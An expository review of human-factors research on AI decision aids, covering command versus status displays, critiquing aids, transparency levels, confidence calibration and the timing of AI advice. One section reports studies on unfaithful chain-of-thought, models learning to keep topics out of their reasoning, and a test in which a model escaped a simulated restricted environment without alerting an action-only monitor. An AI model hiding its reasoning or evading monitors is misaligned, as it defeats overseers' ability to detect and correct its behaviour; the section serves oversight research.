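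Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every command display in such work, since no aid is perfect. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, drew a narrower conclusion from the same experiment. They thought a command display may be better for an urgent problem such as a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions, while a status display may be better when pilots have more time or a wrong action would have very serious consequences.

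The FAA's draft standard later set its threshold for recommendations at the same 70%. In this experiment, an aid with that reliability helped on most approaches and did harm on the rest. Whether such an aid is worth using depends on how severe the harm is, which a reliability threshold doesn't measure.

### A poor route through the storms

The other experiment gave pilots more time. In the early 1990s, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, asked 30 airline pilots to re-plan four flights around bad weather. All of them could sketch a new route on a map and see its fuel use, flight time and turbulence. Ten pilots had only this tool. Ten others could also set limits, such as no more than light turbulence, and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. For the remaining ten, the computer also displayed a route of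 its own at the start.

Smith and colleagues picked the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the computer's first suggestion was poor. The software treated the weather forecast as certain, so it suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have merged. One of the ten pilots with only the sketching tool chose the poor route, as did three of the ten who could ask for a route and four of the ten who received one automatically.

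These numbers are small, and a gap as wide as one in ten against four in ten would appear about 30% of the time even if the tools made no difference. The pilots' behaviour during the task is more informative, because it does not look like laziness. On this flight, the pilots with the automatic suggestion explored more kinds of route than the others. Several of them found the better western route, rejected it because it had moderate turbulence near the end, and went back to the computer's route. They did not ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

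On an earlier flight, pilots who had to draw each leg of the route themselves saw how close it came to the storm, and six of the ten left a wider margin than the computer did. Most of the others looked at the finished route on a national map and thought it seemed fine. Smith and colleagues considered "overreliance" a shallow explanation because the suggestion had changed which information the pilots looked at and which questions they asked.

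But pilots who sketched their own routes sometimes made poor decisions too. The one sketcher who chose the poor route had built it himself, one waypoint at a time, without comparing east with west. Another sketched a detour that used 24% more fuel than the sensible route. On the second flight, where the computer's route was good, four of the ten sketchers but only one of the other 20 pilots took a route that used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer.

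*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) combined the pilots' results with those of 27 airline dispatchers. It found that a recommendation shown early in a person's own evaluation can affect both how they understand the situation and what they choose. Leaving the final decision to an expert is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, because poor advice may already have influenced the expert's judgement.

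Smith and colleagues suggested that the computer offer the best route of each kind, such as one north of the storm and one south of it, so that the pilot would have to compare them. They did not test this, and they warned that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and overlook a better one.

### Commenting on the user's answer

A critiquing aid avoids this early influence because the user has to work on the problem first. The best-known test comes from blood banks, where technologists identify antibodies in a patient's blood that would attack donated red cells. They mix the patient's serum with sample cells whose surface markers are known, and use the pattern of reactions to rule out antibodies one by one. They can easily rule out an antibody the patient does have and not notice.

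In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) describe software they built to follow a technologist's reasoning and comment when a step looked wrong. Across four test cases, technologists who used it misdiagnosed far less often than those with no decision support (p < 0.000005). In a fuller 1999 report, *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*, the team found that the aid eliminated misdiagnoses in the cases its rules covered properly. It also reduced errors in a case the rules did not fully cover, the kind of case in which the flight planner had done harm.

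This is strong evidence that the aid was better than no aid, but the experiment did not include a version that recommended an answer. The task also suited criticism unusually well, because the technologists could all attempt it unaided, it had accepted rules, and they worked in steps that software could check. A critiquing aid is much less useful to someone who has no idea where to begin.

### Where the costs start to rise

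In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over later stages or does more within a stage. As the degree rose, performance improved while the automation was working and workload tended to fall, but people performed worse when it failed and knew less about what was going on.

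The drawbacks were most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. This fits the icing experiment, in which the status display analysed information and the command display chose an action. It also gives the FAA's preference for data over commands some support beyond expert opinion.

The analysis combined results mainly by whether they were statistically significant, so it shows the direction of the effects better than their size. It also covers older automation, but Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that the same trade-offs reappear with AI, because learned models change how a system works but not the basic ways in which it affects its users. Their argument is plausible, but the paper is theoretical and has no new experiment to support it.

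### Supporting the reasoning from the start

Zhang's (2025) doctoral thesis at LMU Munich, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, returns to the problem of choosing a diversion airport. In Zhang's terms, people reason forward when they go from the situation towards a decision, and backward when they start from a finished answer and check whether it fits. A recommendation invites backward reasoning, and checking it is an extra task on top of the decision. The pilots Zhang interviewed said they would not trust an AI blindly, but they also did not want to question its advice case by case.

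Zhang and colleagues designed two prototypes and discussed them with eight professional pilots. One prototype ranked the surrounding airports and recommended up to three. The other displayed "local hints" throughout the flight, flagging problems at nearby airports, such as a storm on the way or a poor runway surface, without recommending any airport. The pilots viewed the hints favourably. During normal flight they keep track of the airports around them and make sure they always have a plan B, so they did not see a diversion as a single moment of choice.

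Zhang's team then tested four versions of a diversion tool with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. One was a table of airport data with no AI. Another gave recommendations once an emergency had begun, a third gave continuous hints, and the fourth gave both. Each pilot used one version in three scenarios. The third scenario contained a trap, because the AI's evaluation made Hanover look like the best airport but did not account for heavy traffic there.

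Significantly more pilots chose Hanover with the recommendations than with the plain table. Hints, alone or combined with recommendations, reduced this problem compared with recommendations only, but pilots with hints were still more likely to choose Hanover than those with the table. Flagging one airport in red but not another is already a mild form of advice, and an aid that informs can also lead users to overlook what it fails to account for.

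The recommendations did not save time compared with the hints either, because pilots spent the time gained reviewing the recommendations. They did save time in the second scenario, when combined with hints. Pilots who had followed the hints during normal flight already had a plan, and the recommendation confirmed it. This suggests a recommendation can be most useful to people who have nearly made up their minds. Interruptions between normal flight and the emergency weakened the effect, and some pilots went back to checking the AI's answer.

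The study averaged only eight pilots per version and used one scenario built around a known gap in the software, so it cannot show how often recommendations would mislead crews in service. The pilots said that collecting the facts from many sources was harder than choosing an airport once they had them, and they praised even the plain table for putting the facts in one place. A designer who begins with the recommendation may be automating the step where users need the least help.

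### Evidence for and against a hypothesis

The computer scientist Tim Miller made a related proposal in his 2023 paper *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* He argued that most AI aids recommend an answer and then defend it. He proposed "evaluative AI", in which the user puts forward hypotheses and the AI gives evidence for and against each one without recommending one.

One way to build it uses a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *e*, this is

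log [ P(*e* if *h* is true) / P(*e* if *h* is false) ].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose a captain's hypothesis is that the storm will reach airport A only after the aircraft has landed. The storm has slowed down in the last half hour, which happens in 60% of cases where a storm arrives late and 15% of cases where it arrives early. The ratio is 4, so with logarithms to base 2 the weight is +2. But the wind at A has begun to gust, which happens in 20% of late cases and 40% of early ones, so its weight is −1. If the two signs are independent, the total is +1, which means that the evidence doubles the odds in favour of the captain's hypothesis. (The figures are invented.)

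The captain can see the evidence against the plan as well as the evidence for it. But the software produces the percentages, and if it is wrong about how storms behave, both lists will be wrong. The captain also will not see any evidence on a possibility that nobody has raised. Holmberg and colleagues add that the AI still produces its evidence separately from the user's own analysis, so the user may remain partly a spectator.

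In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version based on weights of evidence. People made more accurate decisions with it than with recommendations, and relied on the AI less. But they were also slightly more likely to reject the AI when it was right, a drawback that will grow as models improve.

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, a 2025 experiment by Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, tested a critiquing aid that used a language model. In an investment task, participants used one AI that recommended trades and another that responded to the reasons they gave for their own plans. The responding AI fitted better into people's thinking and led to slightly better results. The recommending AI took less effort to use and offered more ideas that were new to them. New ideas are a real advantage because an aid that builds on a user's own reasoning may never go beyond the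 user's first line of thought. The language model dates from 2024 or earlier, and a stronger one might well have made recommendations the better option.

Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) turn these ideas into a procedure in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*. A team lists the subtasks in a job, proposes what AI could do in each, and describes what would be left for the person. It then rates whether the person would still use and renew the knowledge that the job requires. The team designs screens only after that. In their invented example, a company plans heating systems for buildings. The team rejects AI that would analyse the building data, because planners who no longer did this themselves could not judge the resulting designs. For the planning itself, the planners propose designs and the AI lists points for and against them.

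This conflicts with the meta-analysis, which found that problems mostly start when decisions are automated. Both may be right, since an experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot detect skills that fade over years. But Zinsli and colleagues have not tried their procedure on a real company, and leaving a laborious analysis to people gives them more work.

### When a recommendation is the better choice

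The experiments are fairly good evidence against having an aid make recommendations if it is often wrong, but much weaker evidence against it if the aid is right far more often than its user.

Suppose that users decide correctly in 80% of cases with an aid that only informs them. Another aid recommends an answer and is right in 70% of cases. Users accept 98% of its correct recommendations and catch 20% of its wrong ones. They will be right in 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.20, or about 75%, of cases, which is worse than with the aid that only informs. If the recommending aid is right in 95% of cases and users behave the same way, they will be right in about 94%, or 93% if they catch none of its errors.

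So recommendations from an accurate enough aid can help even if users are not good at spotting its errors. Users will probably get worse at this as the aid improves, since errors become rarer and, as Zinsli and colleagues point out, harder to recognise. Bainbridge's objection to having people approve a system's decisions then applies in full, which raises the question of whether the person and the aid should share the decision at all.

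This arithmetic can fail for two reasons. The first is that some errors do more harm than others. Suppose that, compared with merely informing the user, a recommendation brings a gain *g* when it is right and a loss *l* when it is wrong. If it is right with probability *r*, it is worth giving when *r* × *g* is greater than (1 − *r*) × *l*. At 70% reliability, the loss must be less than about 2.3 times the gain. This limit rises to 19 times the gain at 95% reliability and 99 times at 99%.

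An average can also hide the cases that matter. A route planner that is right on 95% of days may be wrong on most days with fast-growing storms, which are the days when crews need it. The buyer has to know how the aid compares with its users in the difficult cases.

Those are also the cases where users need the most protection. In an online experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked 200 people to guess professions from short biographies, with a recommendation from an AI. Participants were worse at telling good advice from bad on the harder biographies, where they had little idea of the answer themselves, so the recommendations were safest on the easier ones, where people needed them least. The participants were lay people doing a simple task, but the finding fits the icing experiment, in which wrong information did more harm in unfamiliar conditions.

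Lack of time is the other good reason for an aid to recommend an action. The ground-proximity warning, whose good safety record Billings described, is a command display when it sounds "pull up". It is easy to justify by the formula above because an unnecessary climb usually does little harm, a necessary one saves everyone on board, and the crew has no time to study a map of the terrain. The icing commands were harder to justify because the wrong action could itself cause a stall.

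But a recommendation saves time only if the user acts on it without much checking. Zhang's pilots checked the recommendations, and so gained nothing over those given hints. A designer counting on speed should therefore decide in advance that users will act on recommendations before questioning them, train them to do so, and make sure the aid is reliable enough to justify it.

### Matching the role to the conditions

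One system can take different roles at different stages. A diversion aid could show hints throughout the flight, comment on the captain's plan, and recommend an airport only when a fire leaves no time to compare several. The evidence for the pairings below is uneven, and no experiment has compared all three roles on the same task.

| Conditions | Role that suits them | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The aid is sometimes wrong, a wrong action is costly, and the user has time | Inform | Wrong status displays did less harm than wrong commands in the icing experiment |
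| The hard part is collecting facts from many sources | Inform throughout the task | Zhang's pilots praised even a plain table |
| Users can work out an answer but make slips that software can detect | Criticise | Fewer misdiagnoses in the antibody experiment, compared with no aid |
| Users have several plausible explanations or plans to weigh | Give evidence for and against each | Better accuracy than with recommendations in the 2024 test, with slightly more rejection of good advice |
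| There are too many options to search by hand | Recommend the best option of each kind | Pilots who sketched their own routes sometimes wasted fuel; nobody has tested the remedy |
| Users must stay able to do the work without the aid | Inform or criticise, and leave them part of the analysis | Argument by Zinsli and colleagues, not yet tested |
| There are only seconds to act, and an unnecessary action costs little | Recommend one action | The record of ground-proximity warnings |
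| The aid is right much more often than its users, including in difficult cases | Recommend | The arithmetic above, if the aid's errors are not far more costly |

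## Showing what the system is doing and where its limits are

In the diversion example, the aid recommended landing at airport B based on data that did not include the closure of the airport's runway. If the screen had shown the age of the runway data, the captain would have had a reason to call ahead. This would also have helped a captain using the critiquing aid. A designer who has settled the aid's role still has to decide what the aid shows about itself.

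The guidance from Norman, Billings and Klein's group amounts to roughly five things a user needs to see. The entries below are invented.

| What the user needs to see | Autopilot | Ward alert |
|---|---|---|
| Current goal | Holding 35,000 feet, wings level | Estimating the risk of death or emergency transfer within 24 hours |
| Reasons | Correcting for a steady pull to the right | Breathing rate up from 16 to 26 in six hours |
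| Next step | Will disconnect if the correction reaches its limit | Will recalculate when the 14:00 blood results arrive |
| Missing or doubtful data | Left and right airspeed readings disagree | No oxygen reading since 09:10 |
| Distance from its limits | Using 60% of the available correction, and rising | Few similar patients in the training data |

The fourth row matters because users often have facts that the software lacks. In Schrills and Franke's example from emergency care, an algorithm predicts from health records what resources a patient will need. The staff know that the patient does not speak the local language and will need more, but they can correct the prediction only if they can see what information it was based on.

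The Boeing 737 MAX failed on nearly every row of the table. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes its MCAS software, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing assumed the software was fail-safe and could work unseen. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor triggered it when the climb was not too steep. The pilots had no way to tell what the software was meant to do, or even that it was active, and their operations manual did not mention it.

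### How much warning a trend gives

Suppose that a controller is compensating for a slowly worsening fault. At 10:00 it is using 40% of its authority, meaning 40% of the largest correction it can apply, and the figure is rising by 5 percentage points a minute. If *u* is the percentage in use and *r* the rise per minute, the time left is

(100 − *u*) / *r* = (100 − 40) / 5 = 12 minutes.

A display that shows the trend can give the user this figure at 10:00, while an alarm set at 90% sounds at 10:10 and leaves 2 minutes. The trend display therefore gives the user ten more minutes to look for the cause while the controller can still compensate. The crew of the China Airlines 747 had no such figure for their autopilot.

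The trend also distinguishes two situations that look the same on a gauge showing only the current value. A controller that has used a steady 40% for an hour may only be dealing with a crosswind, while one that has climbed from 10% to 40% in six minutes is probably compensating for a worsening problem.

The forecast of 12 minutes assumes that the fault keeps worsening at the same rate. If the rate grows by 1 point a minute every minute, the controller reaches its limit after about 7 minutes, and the alarm at 90% sounds only about 50 seconds before that. Measurement noise also makes the rate uncertain. If the true rate could be anywhere from 4 to 6 points a minute, the display should show "10 to 15 minutes" and update the range as new readings arrive.

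The 12 minutes are also useless if nobody looks at the display. In Norman's replay of the fuel leak, a crew member who had read about the incident still missed the turning wheel. Van den Eijkel and colleagues found that pilots did much better with an engine gauge they were already scanning, so a trend display probably belongs beside something the user already checks. Designers still have to decide separately when the system should interrupt a user who has not looked.

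### Three levels of transparency

The best-known attempt to organise such information comes from Jessie Chen and colleagues at a US military research laboratory. Their "situation awareness-based agent transparency" model, or SAT, has three levels:

- **Level 1:** what the system is doing, including its goal, status and plan.
- **Level 2:** why it is doing it, including its reasoning and the constraints it is working under.
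- **Level 3:** what it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is.

The levels follow a standard account of situation awareness, in which a person first perceives what is happening, then understands it, then anticipates what comes next. In one experiment on a robot accompanying a squad of soldiers, Level 1 covered the robot's current resources, Level 2 its priorities while following the squad, and Level 3 the effect on its future resources.

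The clearest results come from experiments in which participants defended a base with unmanned vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. A software agent proposed plans, and participants had to pick the best one based on speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities. In the first experiment, every participant used three versions of the display. One showed only the basic plan, another added the agent's reasoning, and the third also added its projections and uncertainties. When the display showed more information, people accepted more good proposals and rejected more bad ones. Designers want both improvements, because an increase in acceptance alone could simply mean that people had become more compliant. A second, similar experiment also found that people responded correctly more often when they had more information.

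Other experiments found no benefit. In one, people supervised a robot that announced what it saw and did, such as "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left." Adding that it was turning to avoid a collision did not improve their awareness of the situation. This is unsurprising. The added reason technically met Level 3, but anyone could have guessed it, so it gave people no useful information.

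Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the published tests of the model and judged them insufficient to validate it. Performance only sometimes rose with the level of transparency, and the effects on situation awareness were few and weak. They also found that designers had assigned the same kind of information to different levels across displays, and sometimes within a single display. A buyer who asks for "Level 3 transparency" therefore can't be sure what information the display will show.

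Another weakness is that the experiments added information cumulatively, usually adding Level 2 to Level 1 and then Level 3 to both. They therefore cannot show whether projections would help without the reasons, or whether a statement of uncertainty alone would provide most of the benefit, which is what a designer with a small screen most needs to know.

### What the reviews found

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched for experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, whether or not they used Chen's model. They kept 17 of 1,575 papers, eight of them based on that model. On balance, the evidence suggested that transparency improved awareness and performance when people were responding to proposals or supervising the automation. The evidence was weaker when people only monitored the automation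 and had nothing to decide.

Workload increased in only two of the experiments. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the display. In the other, the increase came mostly from participants' answers to questions about physical effort, and the experimenters suspected that participants were reporting the extra reading. In the remaining experiments that reported workload, it stayed the same or fell.

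These results come mostly from students and members of the public. In 12 of the 17 experiments, participants had no expertise in the task, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Results can also depend on how situation awareness is measured. In one experiment, it was better when measured by testing what participants knew, but not when measured by their own ratings. Van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that such ratings mostly reflect confidence.

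Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) pooled results statistically in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. Their analysis also suggests that transparency can accompany more accurate use of automation without increasing time or perceived workload. The average gain in overall task performance is less certain, and because the displays differed so much, an average would be hard to apply to any one of them.

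### Three experiments in a nuclear control room

Some of the most informative results come from three simulator experiments with licensed nuclear operators, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019).

The first two concerned automation of individual components, such as a controller for one part of the plant. The more transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the component involved, and some versions added spoken messages. Operators found the work less complex with these displays. Van de Merwe and colleagues also list faster responses to upsets, better detection of deviations and more complete start-up sequences among the benefits at component level.

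Situation awareness did not improve in the first experiment, where the feedback covered only what equipment had failed, but it did in the second, where spoken messages also gave the reason for the failure. This fits Chen's second level, although the operators rated their own awareness.

In the third experiment, an automated agent started up the whole plant from cold while the operators monitored it and stepped in when it was interrupted. Operators in the less transparent condition had to infer the agent's progress from the plant's readings. The other operators had two extra displays showing the agent's current step, alerts, planned actions and history. These displays are close to what the guidance asks for, but they didn't improve situation awareness, workload or success at the task. Operators who had them also detected fewer deviations in the plant and did less checking.

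Skraaning and colleagues, apparently referring to this experiment, later wrote that such displays may overload operators and distract them from core tasks. Distraction seems the likelier explanation, since the operators reported no extra workload. A screen full of the agent's activities can draw attention away from the plant. The tidy list of completed steps may also have reassured the operators.

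Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that transparency may be a powerful remedy for hidden automation at the component level, but that developers should be cautious about assuming the same for systems that act as agents, as many current AI systems do. The extra displays in the experiment were separate from the ones operators normally used, so a better-integrated design might still help.

### Confidence figures

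An autopilot's limit is a known angle or force, so an engineer can build a gauge for it. A learned model has no limit of this kind. The nearest equivalent is an estimate of how likely its output is to be right, and users can rely on that estimate only if someone has checked its accuracy.

A confidence figure is calibrated if the aid is right in about 80% of the cases where it gives 80%, in about 60% of those where it gives 60%, and so on. In symbols, for every stated confidence *p*,

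P(correct, given stated confidence *p*) = *p*.

Testers group past cases by the aid's stated confidence and compare that confidence with the share of cases the aid got right. The average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group, gives a single score. Suppose an aid states 90% confidence in 500 cases and is right in 80% of them, and states 60% in another 500 and is right in 62%. The gaps are 10 and 2 points, so the score is 6 points.

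Calibrated risk figures are useful only if they also differ between patients who deteriorate and patients who do not. On a ward where 4% of patients deteriorate, software that showed a 4% risk for every patient would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a nurse choose whom to visit first.

An aid can also be well calibrated overall but badly miscalibrated for one group of cases. Suppose that a system for reading scans states 90% confidence in 1,000 cases. Of these, 900 come from the type of scanner it was trained on, and it is right in 855 of them, or 95%. The other 100 come from a new scanner, and it is right in 45 of them. In total, it is right in 900 of the 1,000 cases, which matches its stated confidence. But a doctor who uses the new scanner will see "90%" on readings that are wrong more often than right. Buyers should ask for calibration results on their own equipment and patients.

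A language model can state a percentage if a user asks for one. That percentage is also generated text, and testers have to check it against outcomes in the same way.

### Cases unlike the training data

The new scanner is an example of a case outside the training data, which designers have to detect with a separate check.

A simple check asks whether each reading falls within the usual range, but it misses unusual combinations. Suppose that temperature and pulse tend to rise together in the training patients, with a correlation *c* of 0.8. Let *a* and *b* be a new patient's temperature and pulse, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. A standard measure of how unusual the pair is, the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

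*d*² = (*a*² − 2*cab* + *b*²) / (1 − *c*²).

A patient whose temperature and pulse are both 1.5 above average has a *d*² of 2.5. If the temperature is 1.5 above average but the pulse is 1.5 below, *d*² is 22.5. With normally distributed readings, only about 1% of the training patients would exceed 9.2, so the check would flag the second patient even though neither reading is unusual by itself. Large models have too many inputs for this exact calculation to work well, so designers often measure distance within the model's internal representation of the case.

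*Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) mentions another method, called "arguing machines", in which a case is referred to a person when two independently trained systems give different answers. This method will not catch an error that both systems have learned from similar data.

Neither method detects what the inputs leave out, such as the language a patient speaks. The model may also handle an unusual case well, so a strict check will produce many needless warnings.

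The display should distinguish an unfamiliar case from a finely balanced one. A risk of 50% could mean that the training data included many similar patients and half of them deteriorated, or that it included almost none and the estimate is unreliable. In the first situation, another blood test may settle the question. In the second, the nurse should probably set the estimate aside and rely on her own assessment.

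### What explanations do to reliance

Early experiments cast doubt on whether explanations help users catch an AI's errors, as developers often hope. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) reported that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The study used far weaker AI systems than current ones, but there is little reason to think that more fluent explanations would be less persuasive.

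The experiments on military planning had better results, perhaps because the displays gave people facts they could compare with the criteria for a good plan. If the goal is to reach an area within ten minutes and the display shows that a plan would take 14, the user can reject the plan. Users can't check a recommended plan this way when the explanation only lists reasons in its favor.

Even in this kind of task, transparency can reduce checking. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports that people with more transparent automation verified its advice less and decided faster. The paper counts both as benefits, and they are if the extra information replaces the check. On high-risk missions, people verified more and got better at rejecting wrong advice, but their workload was higher. So people still checked, and they seem to have reserved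 the effort for decisions that mattered more.

Dettling and colleagues doubt that explanations can solve the problem, because a person who reads them is still only approving someone else's answer. They propose dividing the AI into small units that each do one job a person can follow. In their railway example, "identify trains affected by the disruption at location X during time window Y" is a good unit because a controller can name its inputs and check its result, while "select the best rerouting strategy" is a poor one because it hides several trade-offs. Nobody has yet built or tested such a system using their method, and the method gives up whatever a larger model could gain by considering everything at once.

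### Whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. As a display, this text covers the goal, the reasons and the next step in ordinary words, but it is useful for catching errors only if it reflects what produced the answer.

Testers can check whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by asking it a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint that suggests a particular option. If the answer changes, the hint influenced it, and faithful reasoning would mention the hint. Anthropic researchers ran this test in 2025 for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. A doctor reading such reasoning would usually have seen a plausible medical argument that didn't mention the hint.

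Those models are now old. Later research has mostly studied a slightly different question, whether an overseer can detect bad behaviour by reading the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) argued that such monitoring was a promising but imperfect safeguard, and that developers could easily lose it through their own design decisions.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models were poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which makes it harder for them to hide anything there. But by November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* had found that better base models and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to solve problems without writing anything down. It also found that reinforcement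 learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reached a similar conclusion from its own tests in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended, which is close to what Christoffersen and Woods called observability. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

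*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), reports that, without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could solve only problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models omit things without being told to.

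For decision aids, the 40-minute figure probably matters more. Many choices in a cockpit or on a ward take an expert far less time. If a model can reach its answer without writing out its reasoning, the accompanying rationale may not contain the steps that produced the answer. The rationale may still be correct and helpful, but users should check its claims against the source data.

Monitoring only a system's actions does not fully replace reading what it writes. In another AISI test, models tried to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked only their actions. In the version of the test with the weakest protections, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of the runs. The monitor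 caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They measure this by mutual information, which is how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The method improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and it made other models' reasoning more relevant to their final answers. These results do not prove that the reasoning gives a complete account of what drove an answer.

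### Showing less, and in layers

A common objection to the checklist is that every item takes up space and attention. Questionnaire results mostly do not support this objection, since few experiments found a higher workload. But the third nuclear experiment suggests that questionnaires can fail to detect this extra demand, because operators who felt no busier still overlooked more of what was happening in the plant.

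The length and form of the information seem to matter more than the number of topics it covers. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* notes that transparency can lower workload by reducing guesswork, for example when a robot reports the cause of an abnormal road condition, but that long explanations and complicated animations can raise it. In the nuclear experiments, short notes beside the relevant component helped, but two additional screens did not.

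Time pressure limits how much any display can help. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to choose a vehicle for each mission with automated advice. Greater transparency made their use of the advice more accurate, but it did not offset the harm from the shorter deadline. Designers should therefore assume that a hurried user will read only the first line of a display.

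The usual compromise is to layer the information. The ward alert could show the risk, any missing data and a warning about an unfamiliar patient on its first screen, with the reasons one tap away and the full readings behind them. The warnings belong on the first screen because a user who does not know that something is missing has no reason to tap. There is little direct evidence for layering, and in one of the squad-robot experiments, adding the factors underlying the surface information did not improve people's awareness. A deeper layer may still be useful when someone occasionally needs to investigate, but designers should not rely on it to keep users informed from minute to minute.

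Some automation should show almost nothing of what it is doing. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control in cars, which silently corrects skids and saves thousands of lives a year. A driver in a skid has no time to read an explanation. For opaque AI systems, Skraaning and colleagues suggest a middle course, a "translucent box" that gives operators a limited but useful view of the system's workings, though they had not found an established method for designing one.

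When an aid produces hundreds of outputs, designers also have to choose which cases a person sees. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that marked student tests, and then to design a better interface on paper. Each participant had 20 minutes to oversee 82 answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started re-marking every answer by hand, found they could not finish, and felt frustrated or useless.

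Their designs tried to prevent this. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers, for example by collecting unusual answers or those near the pass mark. Three groups wanted confidence scores, and one participant would have started with the answers where the AI was least confident, "where they need me most". Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer because it encouraged people to mark everything again. Faas and colleagues suggest that users may learn more about the AI's strengths and weaknesses from its average certainty for each type of exercise than from a separate figure for every answer.

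Some groups also wanted the AI to look like a colleague, with a human name in one design and a dancing penguin in another. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like appearance may make users more biased in the AI's favour.

Nobody has tested whether people catch more errors with these interfaces. Sorting by confidence moves the AI's confident mistakes to the bottom of the list, where a busy overseer is unlikely to reach them. An interface that sorts this way should also show the overseer a random sample of the confident answers.

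## Choosing when the aid speaks

Even good advice does little for a user who sees it too late, and advice that comes too early can replace the user's own thinking. The designer therefore has to decide whether the user or the aid gives an opinion first, and when the aid should interrupt a user who has not asked for help.

### A trial of both orders

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the doctor listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Two graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from.

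The AI was a version of GPT-4 with a long set of written instructions. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted the case into the system and read its analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors first answered using ordinary sources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's analysis, and kept or revised their answers. For both groups, the system could also combine the two opinions in a table that showed where the doctor and the AI agreed or disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. After that, the doctor could question the AI freely.

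| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 75% |
| Doctors with the AI's opinion second | 82% |
| Doctors with the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (90% in the paper's abstract) |

Both orders clearly beat the usual resources. The 75% is the AI-second group's score on its first answers, so that group's 7-point gain includes any improvement from looking at the case again.

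The 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points in favour of AI-second to 8 points in favour of AI-first, and Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a 10-point gap. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, but this was one of several secondary comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.026 would usually be.

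The most likely explanation for this result is that the AI was better than the doctors at these cases, so doctors who adopted its answer usually did better. Written cases also suit a language model, because someone has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. But the advice did not always help. In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after the doctor saw the AI's opinion, but fell in 12.

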